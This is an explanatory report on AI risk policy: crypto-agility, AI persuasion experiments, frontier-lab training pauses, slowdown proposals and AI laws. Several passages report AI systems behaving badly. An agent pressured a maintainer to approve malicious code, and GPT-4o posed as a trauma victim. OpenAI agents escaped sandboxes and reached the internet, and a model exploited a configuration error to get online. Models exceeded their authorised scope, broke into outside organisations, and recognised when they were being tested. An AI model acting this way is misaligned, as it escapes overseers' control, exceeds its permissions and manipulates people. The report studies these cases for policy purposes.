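"Crypto-agility" means that an organisation can replace an encryption method without rebuilding the system around it. It is the only main response that doesn't depend on guessing which mathematics will remain secure. The NSA tells buyers to choose equipment with enough memory and processing power for future methods, and to list everywhere they use encryption now.

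Listing every place that uses encryption is often the hardest part of changing methods, because many applications and devices contain their own copy of the encryption code and each copy needs a separate update. Agility, the ability to switch methods easily, also creates a security risk. If a system accepts several methods, an attacker may be able to trick it into using the weakest, so operators have to switch off old methods promptly.

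### Who should hear first

Private disclosure gives people time to prepare before an attack becomes public. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it in late July. The designers withdrew the method 17 hours after publication. Anthropic told several cryptographers about the lattice papers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. Anthropic also told the US government.

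A few weeks' notice was enough for a method nobody used and for a theoretical result, but it would be far too short for a practical attack on RSA. The usual 90 days' notice for software flaws works because a company can often repair its own program in that time, whereas millions of organisations would need years to replace RSA. Keeping an attack secret for that long would be difficult, especially if other AI companies' models could find it too.

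Secrecy carries its own risks. Anyone who steals the research gets the attack without having to discover it, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking. Governments also have mixed motives. The NSA both collects foreign communications and protects American ones, so a secret weakness in encryption could make the first job easier and the second harder.

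In late November, an Anthropic engineer's link to CIRG's website set off speculation that AI had broken the encryption used by banks. Some experts said the lack of information caused needless panic, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

An independent panel such as CIRG could tell the public how serious a finding is without revealing how the attack works. It did this well for the lattice papers, though its task was easier because Anthropic was about to publish everything. CIRG hasn't explained how it will choose cases or whether it has any formal authority, and no such panel has publicly assessed the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. Until one does, organisations have to take the agency's word for the danger, but the advice to migrate was already sound before the warning.

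## AI that persuades better than human experts

In experiments published in 2026, AI models beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers at changing strangers' minds in text conversations. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by talking to them. It can defeat technical safeguards, since strong encryption doesn't protect data if someone persuades an employee to hand over the password. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons the listener can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception.

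### The experiments

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence. The team, which included researchers from AISI and Oxford, released it as a preprint in June. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then randomly paired each participant with a human or an AI model that tried to change their mind. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated the proposal again afterwards. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuader's effect is the difference in final agreement between the participants it tried to persuade and the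 control group.

The human experts were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment used the same method with canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations before.

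| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect above the AI average. AI's lead was smaller among participants who already knew a lot about the issue, and among those who already leaned towards the proposal.

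In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus from the study. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, about three times as much.

That ratio compares increases, so total donations did not triple. It is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3p to 18.1p. But people give up a few pence of an unexpected bonus more easily than their savings. Linch warns in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that the result may not carry over to ordinary donations.

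The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the experiments can't show whether knowing would have made a difference.

Most of the persuasive effect faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants rated the policy proposals again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

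### Why AI had the advantage

AI can write much more than human debaters in the time available. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' speed and length. They also gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have written in their place.

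Coaching helped little, and the unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The coached debaters did about as well as the slowed AI, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Slowing the AI also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Some of the original gap may have come from the chat software, which stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

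Some of the same researchers had already linked persuasion to the number of claims a model makes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

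Training for persuasion also made chatbots more persuasive. The team built a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the effect of a much larger version of GPT-4o. The team estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only about 1.6 points.

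The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Another model, told to invent information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying doesn't seem to be what makes the models persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* offers a simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy, that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

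### How strong the evidence is for each fear

The best evidence comes from experiments on voters. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. About one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in ten in the other two countries. The researchers told all participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

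*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour, so a shift in opinion is a poor guide to how many votes a chatbot would win.

Fraud is a reasonable fear because scams need people to run them, and a model could do that work in thousands of conversations at once. The experiments test this only indirectly. In the donation experiment, AI persuaded strangers to give money, but only small amounts and to a genuine charity. Some of the largest known AI frauds have relied more on impersonation than argument. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

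A covert experiment on the discussion site Reddit more closely resembled dishonest persuasion. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o argue with users of a forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, it did better than 98% of human users and posed as people including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic for that reason. It still differs from most scams in that the forum's users had asked for counterarguments.

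There is much less evidence about pressure on employees with sensitive access. In the clearest case, an agent in AISI's July tests pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. One refusal is little evidence of how often such pressure would work. The threat would be nearly as serious even if persuasion wears off within months, because the employee has to give in only once.

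The most speculative fear is that AI could influence the people who make decisions about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a model with its own goals might sway the people auditing it, but they did not test this. Auditors already depend on models to some extent. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could also use its models to gain influence by choosing which positions the models argue for.

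### Why persuasion is harder outside an experiment

Participants in these studies were paid for their attention. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections supports him. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent more than 3 million text messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations between its AI agents and voters, or roughly one for every 86 messages. If those conversations had changed voting intentions as often as the ones in the American experiment did, they would have changed the intentions of about 1,400 people across all of the firm's campaigns, and some of those people would have changed back before election day.

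Texting also removes much of AI's advantage, because messages are short. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that Convos, another company in this business, steers its bots towards a single sentence, an introduction and a question. In the experiment, AI with slowed replies and short messages did no better than a coached debater, though Convos' bots still reply within 30 seconds.

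The cost of reaching people also limits how much AI saves. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign, but it is far smaller than the drop in the cost of writing messages.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that success in experiments doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections and polls can be wrong for many reasons. His other example is more relevant. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT described five, none of which reached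 a significant audience. But that report dates from 2024, when the models were weaker.

Rival campaigns can use the same tools, so their efforts may partly cancel out. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one. Competition offers less protection when one side has a better model, or when nobody is arguing the other case to the target of a scam.

Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping public debate, is between that of a typical person and a typical professional. The sceptics are probably right about unsolicited messages, but their argument is weaker for assistants and companion chatbots, which already have people's attention for hours a week. Repeated conversations might also renew an effect that would otherwise fade, though Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test this.

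### Disclosure and bans on manipulation

The most common proposal is to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. CBS News reports that most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters this. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that users know, unless it is obvious. Such rules help people decide whether to take part, and would make it illegal for a bot to pose as a trauma counsellor. But they probably do little to make a chatbot less persuasive once the conversation has started, since the chatbots in the election experiments persuaded people who knew they were AI.

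Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban is separate from the Act's powers over general-purpose models. A chatbot built to run scams would probably meet that definition. A campaign chatbot that overwhelms voters with mostly accurate claims probably wouldn't, because regulators would have to show both manipulation and significant harm.

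China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to tell users they were talking to an AI and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. It would also have banned emotional manipulation. Such rules address the case the sceptics' argument covers least well, where a person already talks to the same chatbot every day.

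### Testing before release and OpenAI's thresholds

Developers could measure persuasion before release, as they do with hacking. The 2026 experiments show that this is possible, though recruiting thousands of people takes much longer than running a benchmark. Testing a model in a single conversation with a stranger might also underestimate how persuasive an assistant could be with months of a user's messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies disagree about how much personalisation helps. The tests also create a risk, because transcripts that record how far each conversation changed someone's mind could help train a more persuasive model. AISI withholds most of its transcripts partly for this reason.

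OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, treated persuasion as one of its main risk categories. The company removed it in April 2025, when it limited the framework to severe harms that met several other conditions, such as being sudden or irreversible. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. That still appears to be the arrangement, since the ratings reported for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 don't include one for persuasion. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

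OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for mass political persuasion, where the effects fade and rivals can respond, than for an agent that needs to persuade only one administrator to grant it access. The damage from such an agent could be sudden and irreversible, and misuse investigations would do little to stop it if it were working inside OpenAI, where there is no customer account to suspend. Even if every large company adopted a strict threshold, others could still build persuasive AI, because researchers in the 2025 experiments made a small open-weight model as persuasive as GPT-4o.

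## Attempts to slow development

Slower progress in AI would give people more time to prepare for all of these dangers, including hacking and agents that misbehave inside the companies that built them. Narrower measures, such as screening DNA orders or improving encryption, each address only some of them. In 2026 the idea of slowing down spread from outside campaigners to the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training, and both chief executives said the industry needed to slow down.

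### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technology and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

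The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, published by the US think tank Institute for Progress, says the letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to handle the danger. Fist and Khan consider all three uncertain, but think the US government should prepare the option now, using measures that would cost little if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

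Companies can't easily slow down one at a time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a well-known problem in game theory, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In this invented example, a higher number is a better outcome for the company:

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
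| A slows down | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A continues | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Company A gains a point by continuing, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down together. If each could check that the other had slowed down, they could make an agreement and keep it. But these scores apply only if both companies take the danger seriously. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would prefer to continue even if its rival offered to slow down too.

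### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for companies to start slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cited AI's growing role in building its successors and the July attack on Hugging Face as reasons. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over the internet with a botnet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

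His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's so they could check whether the company kept its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

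Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

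The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to use that time to improve alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing, and to run their operations more carefully. The summer's incidents support each of these aims. Misconfigured tests let Claude models break into outside organisations, training taught OpenAI's agents bad habits, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. But the extra time helps only if companies spend it on this work, and nothing in the first essay requires them to.

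### What the companies paused

Both companies had already halted some work by the time Amodei's essay appeared, and each did so again later:

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Hugging Face attack | RL training of its newest models meant for release | Some training, under tighter security | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
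| OpenAI, August | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, August | Signs that Astra might be Critical | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that met them, and other models | Varied by task | A move to a more secure system |
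| Anthropic, August | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier RL training | Less risky RL training | Several weeks | – |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Work on weaker models, and public releases | 11 days | Additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | None, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Other research | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

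The details about OpenAI in August come mainly from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* and a post by OpenAI. OpenAI moved its safety research to the more secure systems first. Anthropic described its August halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on August 31.

These pauses probably gave the companies time for repairs without slowing their overall research much. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by about 59%. Help Net Security reports that computing power for other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the fall. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has paused work on a model while still using most of its chips.

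The September pause was the broadest. It began when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed on 1 October. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether there were harder routes.

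OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready to resume training, and announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks afterwards. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

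### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

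On 18 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be a corrected version of the shelved model or a separate one. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 did the same work as GPT-6 Astra in about a third of the time, so the shelving didn't stop OpenAI's flagship from becoming more capable. The shelving does show that a bad internal test result can override a commercial release date. But it delayed customers only briefly and didn't limit what OpenAI could do with GPT-6.1 inside the company.

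### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

AI companies once promised to delay any model that crossed a capability threshold until the right protections were in place. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls these promises "if-then commitments". Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore now depends on what other companies do as well as on Anthropic's own models and protections.

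Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 the company promised to define the protections for its next level of risk before any model reached the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having published the detailed warning-sign tests the promise required. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how its levels worked. That is accurate, but it also shows that a company can rewrite a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes burdensome.

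A reasonable argument supports the February change. If one careful company stops and less careful ones carry on, the most advanced models will come from the less careful ones. A promise to pause if others do could also help rivals reach an agreement. But if every company makes the same promise and none can check on the others, they will all wait for someone else to pause first.

### The case against slowing down

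The most common objection to slowing development is that competitors would gain. President Trump rejected Amodei's call, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) accepted part of this argument. He called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

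If Chinese companies carry on at their current pace, an American slowdown can gain only as much time as the US lead before they catch up. Suppose US companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. In that time the US companies make nine months' worth of progress, so they have gained nine months. A gentler slowdown would use up the lead more slowly but would gain no more time in total.

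Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months, so if the US slowed down alone, it could gain a year at most, and only by giving up its whole lead. The lead may be smaller than he thinks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposal, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index, two months after Astra's release. One index is weak evidence, but AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking also suggests a smaller lead.

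Amodei proposes lengthening America's lead over China by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, preventing theft of models, and stopping unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese companies depend partly on distillation, slower American progress would slow them too. But these measures make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly.

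Slowing development would also delay benefits such as the new cures and robotic labour that Fist and Khan mention. Amodei takes this concern seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. How much is delayed depends on what slows down. A limit on new frontier models would still let doctors and scientists use existing models, which they are still finding uses for.

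Other critics object to who would be in charge. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said AI companies should police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, Freedom Bunker reports. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects big companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which partly answers that objection. The concern about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator able to block dangerous training could also misuse that power.

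Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that careful engineering can make the risks very small. This objection matters because the length of the slowdown should depend on how hard the safety problems are. A year or two may be plenty to fix misconfigured tests, but nobody knows how long it would take to align systems more capable than people.

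### The charge of inconsistency

Less than eight weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

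At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed the petition when it launched, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, who said Anthropic's leaders were privately "pedal to the metal" on self-improvement. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* points out that some signatories want faster AI development and others want it slower. Anthropic's filing for investors gave the petitioners some support by describing a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

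Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement, but Amodei has answered similar criticism. In his second essay he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can also pull others towards better safety practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which Amodei listed decisions that had put the company at some disadvantage, including delaying the release of Mythos, filtering biology requests strictly and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, answered the charge by saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

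The prisoner's dilemma explains why someone might, without hypocrisy, want a rule for everyone but decline to follow it alone. But that defence doesn't cover Anthropic's lobbying, because the draft AI safety bill the company gave Congress in September left out pacing. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

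On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. This delay is the company's main new evidence of good faith. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 extra staff to safety work. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

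But six weeks is short compared with the acceleration. If a company working 1.9 times as fast as before stopped all work for six weeks, it would be back on its old schedule less than seven weeks after restarting (6/0.9 ≈ 6.7). Anthropic stopped only one part of its work. The delay is a commercial sacrifice and shows that a company can slow down alone to some extent, but it is far shorter than the year or two Amodei wants.

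### Why limiting releases is not enough

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, after Amodei's first essay, Elon Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Anthropic now does some of this by holding back new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Fortune (2026) reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that US officials' concerns delayed the full release of GPT-5.6.

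Such limits work against hackers and would-be bioterrorists, who need access to the model, but not against a model that misbehaves inside the company or helps design its successor. The July attack, for example, came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Limiting only the release of models could speed up internal research, because chips that would have served customers could run research agents instead. The company would also lose revenue, which might slow it down later, but investors who expect the unreleased model to be valuable may replace that revenue. Outsiders would know less about what the best models can do.

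### What an enforceable slowdown would need

Slowing development first requires something to measure. Computing power is the easiest choice, since inspectors can count chips and check a data centre's electricity use, but a fixed limit weakens as methods improve. Suppose that each year the computing power used in training grows fourfold and better methods make it three times as productive, for twelvefold growth overall. Freezing computing power would cut that to threefold, and progress that used to take one year would take about 2.3 years (ln 12 / ln 3). But if AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, growth under the freeze would be ninefold, and the same progress would take about 1.1 years.

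Amodei prefers limits on capability. A qualified agency would set thresholds, and regulators would block the training or use of models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. These limits target the danger more directly, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he does not say what the thresholds should be. Regulators would also have to rely on tests that models can increasingly detect, and many of these tests can be run only after much of a model's training is complete.

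On 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which developers can track while a model is still training. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's data was about 0.91, and the company saw major advances in hacking and mathematics once the loss fell below 0.8. A limit just above 0.70 would stop developers before he expects further new abilities to appear. But the data come from OpenAI's private code, so companies would need a shared test before they could compare results. Pachocki also acknowledged that longer reasoning makes a model more capable without changing its loss, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

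A law could also limit automated research. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help develop the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. This would allow at most four to six generations a year in which each model helps build the next, however fast AI became at research. Anthropic already applies a 14-day waiting period to itself, which would allow 26 generations a year. A waiting period would be useful for slowing a runaway acceleration, but it would hardly affect today's pace, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

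The limits that best track the danger are the hardest to check. An inspector can't tell from a data centre's power use whether its chips are serving customers, doing safety research or designing a new model. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would need detailed records of what each model did and staff willing to explain them. Such records can have gaps, as METR and Redwood showed when they found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring. The safety exception would also cause disputes, since a better way to train obedient models may also make them more capable.

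Evaluators with access to the companies could do much of this work within one country, but it would be far harder between countries, because neither the US nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors read its companies' research logs. An international agreement might therefore have to start with limits on chips and power, even though such limits weaken with time. In September the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could give officials some practice in sharing information but provides no verification.

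The companies would also have to agree. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause certain work and notify its rivals, who would then pause similar work. Nothing like this happened in 2026. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and no other developer has publicly accepted Pachocki's limits. Rivals who agree to limit their progress may break competition law, so they would need a government's permission. A law binding every frontier company would avoid that problem and also cover companies that did not want to join.

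Everyone needs to know in advance when the slowdown ends. If the rule is vague, a company can declare itself ready whenever waiting becomes too expensive. Anthropic's current delay, for example, will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. Pachocki would lift his limit once researchers reached a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for reading a model's chain of thought. That is much clearer, but nobody knows whether such a method is possible, so the limit could last for decades or, more likely, be abandoned under commercial pressure. Amodei's waiting period would expire unless an agency extended it. This makes it easier for companies to accept, but the agency would need enough expertise and independence to keep refusing companies that believe they are ready.

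## Laws, accords and outside inspection

The companies that paused in 2026 did so voluntarily, and each decided when to end its own pause. By December, the European Union and several US states had laws on frontier AI, but most of these required developers to describe and report risks without limiting what they built. The US federal government relied on a voluntary accord. METR had started closer inspection inside Anthropic, on terms that Anthropic could change.

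### What binds developers

The main rules differ most in their penalties:

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main demands | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful (usually above 10^25 training operations) | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
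| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
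| White House accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Use internal and external auditors | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and restrict the model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. New York's $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, so the state laws probably work more through publicity than through the fines.

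Even the EU's rules are vague about inspection. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, under which they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't specify what this means, and that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 deals with independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with a register of AI auditors. An audit does little good if the company can pick an undemanding auditor.

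The White House accord has no legal force. According to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it left open the possibility of later regulation, but President Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry could give some voluntary promises more weight. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might have a case against a company that published a safety policy and secretly ignored it, even if no law required the policy.

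### A model that never leaves the company

A developer could train a model with Astra's hacking abilities and use it only for its own research, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the July attack.

The AI Act would probably not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Its duties begin when a model goes on the market, and its preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided they aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission would first have to learn that the model existed, and could then argue that a model which writes most of the code in a company's products is essential to them.

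California's SB 53 comes closest to covering this case. It requires developers to address risks from internal use in their safety frameworks and, normally every three months, to send the state a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. California would therefore probably learn that the developer considered the model dangerous, but the state couldn't test the model or stop the developer from using it. The summaries could also be out of date when they arrived, since Anthropic finished training three models between July and October.

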